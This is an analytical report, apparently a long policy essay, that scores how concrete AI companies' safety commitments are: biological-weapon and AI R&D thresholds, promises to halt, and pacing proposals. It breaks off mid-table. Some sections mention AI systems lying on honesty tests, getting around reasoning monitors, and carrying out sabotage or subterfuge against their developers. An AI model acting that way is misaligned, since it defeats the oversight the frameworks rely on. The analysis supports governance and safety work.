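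Each criterion has several indicators (questions for the grader), for a total of 21. To judge credibility, the grader looks for a clear causal pathway from the company's tests and safeguards to a lower risk of catastrophe, empirical evidence that the pathway works, and agreement among experts. To judge robustness, the grader looks for safety margins, overlapping safeguards, stress tests and regular revisions. The grader then gives each criterion a letter from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"), also considering whether the company's effort matches the stakes.

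Alaga and colleagues proposed this method but did not grade any companies. They suggested others could apply it through surveys of independent researchers, audits with access to confidential information, or Delphi studies, in which experts give grades, discuss their reasons at a workshop and then revise the grades.

Most of the rubric concerns adequacy and compliance. The factory's promise to shut the line at a thousand litres an hour would get a poor grade for credibility, even though it is easy to check. Concreteness matters most under transparency, where the grader considers how clear the commitments are. It also matters indirectly under credibility, because a grader can't trace a causal pathway from a safeguard the company hasn't specified.

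Alaga and colleagues expected graders to disagree, because many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively and the six grades might be difficult to tell apart. They gave all seven criteria equal weight, though they doubted that all seven were equally important. The rubric also contains no sample commitments, so a company with a D might not know what to write to get a B.

### SaferAI's study of twelve frameworks

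SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, has gone furthest in turning frameworks into numbers. Its study, by Stelling and colleagues, scores the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria, which makes 780 scores. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- risk identification, or how a company finds out what could go wrong
- risk analysis and evaluation, which includes thresholds and what happens when a model crosses them
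- risk treatment, which covers safeguards and the monitoring of them
- risk governance, which covers who decides and who checks

Each score is 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A framework gets 0% if the company doesn't mention the subject, 25% if it covers the subject partially and 50% if it covers it "moderately". The steps are smaller near the ends because Stelling and colleagues wanted to distinguish a complete absence from a passing mention. One researcher gave initial scores for three of the dimensions and another for governance, then two more checked all the scores for consistency. The team read over 100 pages of frameworks and wrote more than 100,000 words explaining the scores and suggesting improvements.

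Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks. SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, covered all public documents, including system cards and research papers. The team narrowed the scope partly for the reason Zhu gave, that system cards describe past work, and partly because large companies publish far more than small ones. The change makes trends in the ratings hard to interpret. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower in 2025 than in 2024, but some of the drop could be due to the narrower scope.

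The table adds up the published weights of the criteria that most closely match the five parts of a concrete promise, as a rough estimate of how much of the total concerns concreteness.

| Part of a promise | Corresponding SaferAI criteria | Share of total score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Risk thresholds, in words and in numbers | 4.4% |
| Action | Standards for safeguards, precise descriptions of safeguards, policy on halting development | 13.4% |
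| Responsible party | Named risk owners, rules for go/no-go decisions | 3.1% |
| Deadline | How often the company repeats its tests | 1.3% |
| Evidence | Sharing of test results, external reporting, external audits | 5.0% |

These make up about 27% of the total. The share would rise to about a third if it included the criteria on whether a company defines its risk tolerance (the greatest probability and severity of harm it will accept). Most of the remaining weight depends on whether a company has certain practices at all, such as a process for discovering unknown risks, an internal audit function or protection for staff who speak up.

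Stelling and colleagues give lower marks for discretionary language generally, so vague wording lowers a company's score more than the table shows. They make some allowance for companies that submit to outside audits, reasoning that an auditor can verify what a company does even if its public commitments are loose.

A vague promise and an incomplete one can get the same percentage in SaferAI's results, so anyone using them to judge concreteness also has to read the reasons for each score. OpenAI and xAI both score 50% on the policy for halting development, the highest mark any company gets. Stelling and colleagues fault OpenAI's halt clause for not covering the withdrawal of a model already released, and xAI's shutdown statement for being heavily hedged.

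Anthropic has the highest overall score, 34%, and OpenAI has 33%. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, scores 24%, followed by Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), xAI and Nvidia (16% each), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). The median is 18%. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, because version 3.0 came out after the assessment closed. SaferAI last updated its public ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, so the study's figures are based on somewhat older documents.

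### The peer ceiling

Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it matched the highest score among the twelve companies on each of the 65 criteria. Using the usual weights, they got 54%, which they call the peer ceiling.

For example, suppose there are two equally weighted criteria. One company scores 75% and 10%, for an average of 42.5%, and another scores 25% and 50%, for an average of 37.5%. A third company that copied the better practice on each criterion would score 75% and 50%, for an average of 62.5%.

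The ceiling is three times the median, so Stelling and colleagues conclude that most companies could do much better by adopting practices that other companies already use. This suggests that the low scores don't only reflect how new the field is. The gap is widest in governance, where the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%. In risk analysis, the ceiling is only 39%, so copying other companies would help less.

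The 54% figure may be slightly too high. Any score includes some error, and taking the highest of twelve tends to select scores where the rater was too lenient. Practices that work at one company may also not suit another. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score came from a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues count as leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). The researchers point out that companies with less capable models may find it easier to write ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

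### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, publishes a much broader scorecard about twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Existential safety means preparedness for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

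Staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent every company a 35-question survey, which five answered. A panel of seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the domains that matched their expertise. They were free to decide how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The Institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades to get the overall grade.

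Safety frameworks account for one-sixth of a company's overall grade. The Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence to assess them, but its own panel assigned the grades. Because the two scorecards are not fully independent, their agreement that Anthropic and OpenAI have the best frameworks is weaker evidence than it would be if they were.

| Company | SaferAI, framework score | AI Safety Index, safety frameworks | AI Safety Index, overall |
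| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | No framework | D- | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | No framework | D- | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | 16% | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | No framework | F | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | No framework | F | F (0.33) |

The numbers in brackets are on the American grade-point scale, where a C+ is worth 2.3. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C in this one. It missed another C+ by 0.02 points, a margin too small to be much evidence about the company.

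The grades for safety frameworks measure more than wording. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no framework but get a D-, because the reviewers gave them some credit for signing general safety commitments and having dedicated safety teams. xAI, which has published a framework, gets only one step higher. The panel also considered strictness. Reviewers judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed, but one of them complained that its retreat from a unilateral pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic's B- combines these opinions, so a reader can't tell how much each one affected the grade.

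Some of the other indicators don't measure how concrete a company's plans are. Two of the ten information-sharing indicators are whether a company answered the index's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the Institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. A company could do both and still have a vague plan. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends using the index to compare companies' governance, not to rank their products, which seems sensible.

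The Institute acknowledges that it relies mostly on what companies choose to disclose. It often can't tell whether a company has a poor strategy or a good one it hasn't published, and it has to assume that official reports are true.

### Records without scores, and a scorecard that stopped

METR's *Common Elements* quotes what the companies have written about nine subjects that recur in their frameworks, but gives no grades. The subjects include capability thresholds, conditions for halting development, the timing of tests, accountability and updates to the policy.

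This records only whether a policy covers a topic. A company that promises to test its models "regularly" and one that promises to test them every three months would both have an entry under timing, although only the three-month promise gives outsiders a date to check. METR warns that some of the policies differ substantially despite their common elements. Nvidia's and Cohere's, for instance, emphasise the risks of particular uses and don't focus solely on catastrophes. Still, the quotations are more useful than most grades for judging concreteness, because readers can look for qualifiers such as "may" and "as appropriate" themselves.

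AI Lab Watch, a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, assessed leading companies' policies, conduct and safety research to see what they were doing to avert catastrophic risks from AI. Stein-Perlman last updated it on 15 September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, which still uses the project's record of companies' safety research and adds newer papers. The company scores are now too old to describe current practice, but they are useful to compare with SaferAI's ratings from the same year.

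### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

Meta's standing relative to Google DeepMind varies across scorecards. SaferAI's study gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. In the December 2025 AI Safety Index, Google DeepMind was in the top three and Meta was sixth, behind xAI and Z.ai (Fortune, 2025). Meta has since climbed to fourth in the index, but its overall score of 1.32 is far below Google DeepMind's 2.01.

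The main reason is that SaferAI looked only at the frameworks. Google DeepMind does a lot of safety research and publishes more about its models, which helps it on the broader scorecards but didn't count in SaferAI's study. The index's domain grades support this explanation. Google DeepMind leads Meta by three steps on risk assessment (C+ against D+) and by four on both current harms and information sharing, but by only one on safety frameworks. So even the index's panel found the two companies' frameworks fairly similar, and most of the gap in the overall grades comes from other domains. For example, reviewers marked Meta down for harm to children on its platforms. A scorecard on current harms should count that, but it isn't evidence about the wording of Meta's plans.

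Google DeepMind has no lead in SaferAI's study because of how its policies are worded. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, said in 2025 that the company scored comparatively low, despite some good safety research, because its policies contain few solid commitments. Stelling and colleagues likewise found that Google DeepMind used more discretionary phrases, such as saying that its safety arguments "may be updated if deemed necessary". Meta was more explicit about how a catastrophe could unfold and about watching for new risks after releasing a model. Meta scores 41% on risk modelling, the step-by-step analysis of how harm could come about, while Google DeepMind scores 13%.

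None of this makes Meta's framework clearly more concrete. Google DeepMind scores higher on risk treatment, with 27% against Meta's 20%, partly because it describes its safeguards in more detail. Meta's overall lead is also smaller than it looks from the headline figures. Averaging the four dimension scores gives 21.25% for Meta and 20.5% for Google DeepMind, a gap of about three-quarters of a point. If SaferAI's raters had given Google DeepMind's policy on halting development 50%, as they did Meta's, instead of 10%, its total would have risen by 1.3 points, putting it ahead of Meta.

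The comparison is imperfect because the Summer 2026 index covers later versions of some frameworks. But the broader scorecards already put Google DeepMind well ahead in 2025, so newer documents can't fully explain the difference.

### How well the scores hold up

Changing one score usually makes little difference to SaferAI's totals. An average criterion is worth about 1.5% of the total, so moving it from "partially" to "moderately" addressed adds about 0.4 points. But a rater who was one step more generous to Google DeepMind on 13 average criteria would add five points to its total and move it from fifth place to third. Disagreement of that size could change the order of the companies in the middle, but it is far too small to close the gap between Anthropic's 34% and Cohere's 8%.

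Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable people could score the same passage differently, but say that several researchers reviewed every score until little disagreement remained, and that anyone can check their published reasons. The published reasons are the stronger safeguard. The reviewers checked existing scores rather than rating the passages separately, so nobody can calculate a kappa for them. The Future of Life Institute has several people grade separately but keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate a kappa there either.

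The low percentages also depend on the standard SaferAI chose. It adapted its criteria from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which have had decades to develop their methods. To get full marks on risk tolerance, for example, a company would have to state the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept, such as a chance below 1% a year of more than $500 million in damage. All twelve companies score zero on that criterion. A low total therefore shows how far a framework falls short of mature risk management, possibly because it lacks a practice rather than because its wording is vague.

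Stelling and colleagues say they deliberately set a high standard because investors, regulators and the public may come to expect the same assurance from AI developers as from other dangerous industries. That aim is reasonable, but readers who find the standard too demanding can instead compare companies with the peer ceiling, the score a company could achieve by copying its peers. Anthropic's 34% is about 63% of that ceiling, and the median company's 18% is about a third.

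A more basic limitation is that SaferAI scores whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good. A company could define a capability threshold clearly but set it so high that a dangerous model would never cross it, or hire auditors without the necessary skills. Stelling and colleagues say they would need internal documents and test data to detect such faults. This is a serious gap for measuring adequacy, but it matters much less for measuring concreteness. GovAI's rubric and the Future of Life Institute's panel leave more room for judging quality, so they rely more on the grader's opinion.

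SaferAI also helped to write one of the frameworks it scored, G42's, which came third, ahead of Meta's and Google DeepMind's. Stelling and colleagues disclose this connection wherever they report G42's rank. SaferAI's involvement could have raised G42's score even if the scoring was done in good faith, because its advisers would naturally recommend the practices that SaferAI considers important, and those are the practices in its criteria.

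The conflict of interest has little effect on the general findings. Without G42, the median would still be 18%. The peer ceiling would fall only from 54% to roughly 52%, because G42 has the single highest score on just three criteria: its management risk committee, its commitment to external audits and its standards for protecting models from theft. G42's third place is less reliable, and it would be worth having someone outside SaferAI rescore its framework.

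## How concrete are the triggers and the actions tied to them?

Each of SaferAI's totals summarises 65 judgements, so a reader who wants to know what a company would do if its next model could help a novice make a pathogen has to read the clauses themselves. Two risks allow a fairly direct comparison. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all cover help with biological weapons, and the first three also cover AI that speeds up AI research.

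The wording below comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's framework of April 2025, Google DeepMind's of September 2025, and the 2025 frameworks of Meta and xAI. Any later edition from Meta or xAI would need to be scored separately. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains, alongside its existing thresholds.

The scores use the five-part scheme and take the rest of each framework into account. Under an extra rule added here, a safeguard that must be in place before release, or at all times, gets 2 for deadline, because someone with the company's records could tell when it was missing.

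### Help with biological weapons

The last column gives the points for trigger, action, responsible party, deadline and evidence, in that order.

| Developer | Trigger | What follows | Total | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | A model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Anthropic keeps filters at least as robust as its first ones, along with access controls, attack testing and security measures | 8 | 1, 2, 2, 2, 1 |
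| OpenAI | A model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat | OpenAI withholds the model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk | 8 | 1, 2, 2, 2, 1 |
| Google DeepMind | A model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | Google DeepMind withholds the model until an internal body accepts the safety argument for it | 7 | 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 |
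| Meta | A model gives significant help towards one of Meta's attack scenarios | Meta does not release the model | 7 | 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 |
| xAI | A model answers 1 in 20 or more of a set of restricted questions | The model fails xAI's criterion for deployment | 7 | 2, 1, 1, 2, 1 |

These totals are too close to rank, since changing one doubtful point would reorder them. Where each company loses points is more informative. All five get 1 for evidence because each controls what it publishes about its tests, so none of the five commitments is falsifiable.

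Four of the triggers depend on a word such as "significantly", "meaningful" or "severe", so two scientists could read the same test results and disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold. Anyone with the test logs could check whether a model had crossed xAI's numerical threshold, though xAI chooses the questions. xAI loses its point on the action instead because, as the Future of Life Institute pointed out, it has no procedure leading from a failed test to a decision about release.

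A company can make a vague trigger more precise without turning it into a number. Anthropic has a second threshold, for weapons that nobody has made before, and defines most of its terms in footnotes. The team it describes has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. The model would have to replace a kind of specialist of whom there are perhaps hundreds in the world. The baseline is what the team could do with the best AI models of 2023, and the harm must be at least comparable to that of COVID-19. These definitions make clear what people have to judge, though they could still disagree about a particular model.

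### AI that speeds up AI research

| Developer | Trigger | What follows | Total | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | Logging and checking of all critical development work, security research, alignment assessments and risk reports | 6 | 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 |
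| OpenAI | Fully automated AI research, or a fivefold speed-up | OpenAI halts further development | 6 | 1, 2, 2, 0, 1 |
| Google DeepMind | AI substantially accelerates AI progress, or could automate any Google team that improves AI | Stronger security against theft, and a safety argument before large-scale internal use | 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Meta | None | None | 0 | |
| xAI | None | None | 0 | |

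Anthropic has put the most work into its trigger. It defines "double the rate of progress" as making two normal years' progress in one year. Progress compounds, so if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times, a doubled year needs a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. The rate to be doubled is the fastest that Anthropic has observed over at least three model generations without much help from AI.

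That is close to a 2, but the remaining conditions keep the score at 1. Anthropic must "observe or expect" the doubling, find it "plausible" that automation is substantially responsible, and think that further acceleration "seems likely". If AI tools sped up research enormously but something else slowed it enough to leave the overall pace unchanged, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

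Even access to the records may not settle the question. METR had a high level of access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were significantly uncertain about it. The public has even less evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

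*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* pointed out that Anthropic's twofold trigger would take effect well before OpenAI's fivefold one. But OpenAI's response is stricter, because it is to halt, whereas Anthropic's is mostly a list of projects from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals the company describes as "not hard commitments".

The most concrete consequence of crossing Anthropic's threshold is outside review. If a risk report covers a model past the threshold and has significant redactions, Anthropic must give an outside reviewer a nearly complete version within a week of its board receiving the report, and must ask for public comments within 30 days. This promise scores 9, losing a point only because Anthropic decides whether the model and the redactions qualify. It is also falsifiable, since anyone could see that no review had appeared.

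Google DeepMind's entry scores 1 on every item. The company names each part without defining it precisely. It gives no figure for "substantially" and no size for "large-scale", and it presents its security levels as recommendations for the industry.

### From risk tolerance to safeguard

Stelling and colleagues judge frameworks against a sequence of steps from mature safety industries. A company first sets its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept. It then works out what a model would have to be able to do to push the risk above that level, and sets the capability threshold a little below that point. Next it works out how well its safeguards must perform to bring the risk back down, and it stops if they can't perform that well.

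Here is an example of the chain with invented numbers. Suppose 100 people a year would try to make a pathogen with a certain model, and 1 in 100 would succeed if nothing stopped them. That is one attack a year on average. If the developer will accept one attack in 1,000 years, its safeguards must stop 99.9% of the attempts that would have succeeded. Safeguards that stopped 95% would leave one attack every 20 years, which is 50 times the tolerance. Without a stated tolerance, neither the developer nor anyone else can calculate whether 95% is enough.

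The plans usually fail at the first step, defining a risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25% on this step and that none stated a tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. xAI comes closest on severity, since it focuses on events that could cause more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but it doesn't say what probability of such an event it would accept. Google DeepMind's phrase about added expected harm has the right form, because expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, but the company gives no numbers for it.

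Anthropic instead explains in each risk report whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. This gives readers an argument they can criticise, which is useful, but they don't learn beforehand what level of risk Anthropic would refuse to accept.

Without a tolerance, thresholds depend on words like "severe" and "acceptable", which Stelling and colleagues criticise for lacking any measurable condition. Meta handles this step best. It starts with a catastrophe, such as people of low or moderate skill spreading a known biological agent, and works backwards to the tasks the attackers would need to complete. Testers can then check whether a model helps with those tasks. Meta still has to decide how much help is "significant", but critics can at least see which tasks it thinks matter and point out any it missed.

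Targets for safeguards are weaker still. According to Stelling and colleagues, companies tend to promise to develop safeguards rather than specify them, and the number that should end the chain is almost entirely missing. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the company had settled on a halt at its Critical level without working out which safeguards would end it. Anthropic's minimum standard is better because someone with access could test it by running the same attacks against the company's first filters and its current ones and comparing the results, although this wouldn't show whether either was good enough.

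xAI's limit of 1 in 20 is the nearest thing to a numerical target. However, it applies to questions and not to attackers, who can ask again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 14 times would have a 51% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁴). Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower, but a limit per question clearly says little about what a persistent person could extract.

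Security against theft is the one area with a shared external standard. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, described five security levels for protecting a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to run the model. Level 4 should withstand most routine operations by the best state hackers. RAND also published the measures for each level, so an auditor can check a company's defences against them. Google DeepMind ties its thresholds to these levels.

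Anthropic also mentions level 4, but as a recommendation for the whole industry. Its policy lists these recommendations in a separate column from the company's own plans. They include security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own. Among its own plans, the company promises "moonshot" security projects for AI that automates research. For the more basic weapons threshold, it expects to meet the industry standard continuously but says it can't guarantee this.

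Anthropic no longer tries to list safeguards for future models in advance, because it found such lists "overly rigid". Instead, it describes the kind of argument a developer should be able to make about its models. The company admits that this flexibility means developers may differ greatly over what counts as a good assessment. It would like third parties to judge the arguments eventually, but for now its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether its own arguments are adequate.

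### Promises to stop

The chain is supposed to end with a stop if the safeguards fall short. All five companies have written something of this kind.

| Developer | When it would stop | What loosens the promise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | It has, or is about to have, a model past its AI research threshold and holds a clear lead, or all its rivals with such models have strong safety measures that it doesn't yet match | The first delay ends if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead |
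| OpenAI | A model reaches the Critical level | OpenAI may lower the required safeguards if a rival releases a comparable system without them |
| Google DeepMind | A model that has crossed a threshold has no accepted safety argument, in which case release waits | Adoption may depend on whether other developers do the same |
| Meta | A model would "uniquely enable" an attack scenario and Meta can't mitigate the risk | Other tools may already enable the same attack |
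| xAI | xAI judges that a running system materially and unjustifiably raises the risk of catastrophe | xAI only "may" shut it down |

Anthropic's promise does not cover a close race with a careless competitor. If both reach the research threshold in the same month, Anthropic has no clear lead, so the first condition fails, and the competitor's safety measures are weak, so the second fails too. People worry most about this kind of race, but Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing" in that case. When the first condition is met, the delay scores 6, the same as OpenAI's halt. The action is definite, but what counts as "clear evidence" about rivals' secret projects is a matter of judgement, and Anthropic sets no deadline for starting the delay.

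Anthropic's chief executive makes a broader promise in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He writes that he believes AI can be built safely and adds, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The promise scores 2 for the action, because stopping is completely definite, and 1 each for the trigger and for "we". It gives no deadline or evidence, so the total is 4. The trigger depends on a change of belief among people whose company relies on their current belief, and outsiders could not tell whether that change had happened.

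### Measuring risk against competitors

Most of these loopholes rest on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what other models and tools already create. Meta's "uniquely enable" test is the clearest example, because it doesn't require Meta to stop if an attacker could do the same thing with someone else's model. A company whose models are a few months behind the best would rarely have to stop under such a test.

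Anthropic makes a serious argument that if a single developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also lose its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Its pause would have harmed it considerably and left the world no safer, or possibly less safe. Anthropic wrote in its July policy that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

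However, Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken across the whole industry. If each company may release a model that raises the risk from existing tools by at most 10%, each release also raises the baseline for the next. After ten releases that each add the full 10%, the risk is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6 times what it was, even though every company stayed within its own limit.

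A fixed baseline prevents this. OpenAI's biological threshold compares a model with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons compares it with the AI of 2023, so a rival's new release doesn't affect either one. Both companies do consider rivals later, when they decide what to do about a model that has crossed the threshold.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also put conditions on doing so. OpenAI must stay more protective than the competitor it is responding to, though that isn't much of a limit if the competitor has no protections. Anthropic must publish an analysis of its competitors, the benefits of going ahead and its efforts to warn the public. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. Neither company says how high the total risk would have to be before it could no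 longer use competitors' behaviour to justify going ahead.

The argument about falling behind rivals is also much stronger for halts than for safeguards. A company may well fall behind if it stops training for six months, but it loses very little by blocking requests for help with pathogens, whatever its rivals do.

### Losing control of AI systems

Plans are least detailed for the risk that AI systems will act against their developers. Stelling and colleagues describe the safeguards against this risk as vastly underdeveloped and say that companies typically list open research directions instead.

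OpenAI places several relevant abilities, such as hiding what a model can do and undermining safeguards, in its "Research Categories". These categories don't have High and Critical thresholds like those for biological weapons, so finding such an ability in a model doesn't trigger any specific action. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework proposes automatic monitoring of a model's reasoning for as long as the model can't get around it, and leaves what to do after that to further research.

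xAI does have a number. A model may be deployed only if it lies less than half the time on a test called MASK, which puts pressure on models to say things that contradict what they believe. As a trigger this would score 2, and it is also an unusually lax standard. A system that was dishonest in 49% of the test's cases would pass.

Anthropic sets a threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have both access to sensitive assets and a "moderate capacity" for acting on their own and for subterfuge. Its own plan is to use its risk reports to describe such systems' abilities, its monitoring and the level of risk. That plan scores 9. It is falsifiable because the reports must appear every three to six months, so anybody could notice a missing one. Anthropic again expects, but doesn't guarantee, that it will manage the harder task of making a strong argument that AI systems won't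 carry out disastrous sabotage.

I would not expect better wording to fix most of this.

 

A company can't specify a safeguard that nobody has invented yet, but it can specify what it will do if research hasn't produced that safeguard by the time a model requires it. Apart from the halt clauses, these frameworks mostly don't include such plans.

### Slowing down or pausing

In 2026 the discussion moved from what one company would do about one model to whether the whole industry should slow down. On 4 June Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced AI (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). The condition was that several "well-resourced labs at or near the frontier", in more than one country, agree to stop too (Fortune, 2026). The Council on Foreign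 Relations called this "an extremely complex process of AI arms control" and argued that the race can't slow.

None of this commits Anthropic to anything. If it did, the statement would score 3, with one point each for the condition about other labs, the general idea of slowing or pausing, and the loosely identified group that would do it. OpenAI has endorsed the same option, and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has supported a pause. Their statements score 1 each, for a general action. The Future of Life Institute's complaint about undefined terms applies to all three statements.

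The word "pacing" soon replaced "pausing". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) defined pacing as making sure that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. Leaders of other large AI companies joined the call, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). But "adequate time" is no easier to check than "as appropriate". In November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows what that means".

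Four days later OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested something to measure. He proposed common limits, based partly on perplexity, that developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached "a certain concrete milestone". Perplexity expresses how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^loss, where loss is the average of −ln(probability the model gave to the word that actually came next)

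A model that always gave the right word a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity. The proposal scores 4. "Not crossing" a limit is a definite action, but Pachocki named the measurement without giving its value, and he did not specify the milestone.

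Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's own loss curve and set out the strengths and drawbacks of using loss as a limit. One drawback is that loss covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches it to solve problems and behave as an assistant. Lorica (2026) pointed out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable.

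Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could game a perplexity limit. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text poorly but could still be extremely capable. They still think the limit is harder to game than a promise to write a good safety argument, and that seems right. Kaplan's article is best rated as help with the trigger, because it makes clear what developers would be measuring. If developers agreed on a value and a common set of test texts, the trigger's rating would rise from 1 to 2.

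Amodei made the year's most specific promises in his second essay, on 30 November. He proposed a law under which developers could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models for the first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic would try this voluntarily with a 14-day wait, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It would also delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei's second essay called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", which is in tension with the June statement, although pausing releases is different from pausing development.

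| Statement or proposal | Trigger | Action | Responsible party | Deadline | Evidence | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, option to slow or pause (June) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| OpenAI, endorsement of the option | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind's chief executive, support for a pause | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OpenAI's chief scientist, common limits (November) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
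| Anthropic, 14-day wait (November) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Anthropic, six-week training delay (November) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

Anthropic's two November promises get a 1 for evidence because the outside evaluators now working inside the company could see a breach, but the public probably couldn't. Neither promise came from a trigger in Anthropic's safety framework. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei said no specific incident or concern had prompted the training delay. The framework allows this kind of caution but doesn't require it, so outsiders couldn't have used it to predict the delay.

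These promises are also much more concrete than they are strict. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how long each measure would delay the full automation of AI research. The median estimate was about two months for a legal wait of 60 to 90 days and about two weeks for a 14-day wait, if developers kept it up throughout the period of rapid acceleration. Lifland estimated that the six-week training delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue. Lifland stresses that the estimates for the legal wait are highly uncertain, and suspects that two or three days is slightly too low for the training delay.

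*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a falsifiable version of pacing. From January 2027, developers would spend no more than 15% of their computing power on making AI more capable, and an independent auditor would verify regular disclosures of how they use all of it. Larsen and Dean estimate that this would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by about a year. No developer has adopted the proposal. If one committed to it and published the disclosures, the commitment would score 7, the same as Anthropic's 14-day wait, but unlike the wait it would pass the falsifiability test.

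## Who must act, and by when?

A commitment scores 2 for responsible party if the developer names an office or body, whatever power it has. At the factory above the trout stream, a technician might assess the leak, a safety committee advise on how to respond, the shift manager decide what to do, and the town inspector have the power to veto that decision. Safety frameworks often blur these four roles, so a company can name a committee without making clear whether anyone has to follow its advice.

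### The four roles at Anthropic and OpenAI

The table uses Anthropic's policy of July 2026 and OpenAI's framework of April 2025.

| Role | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
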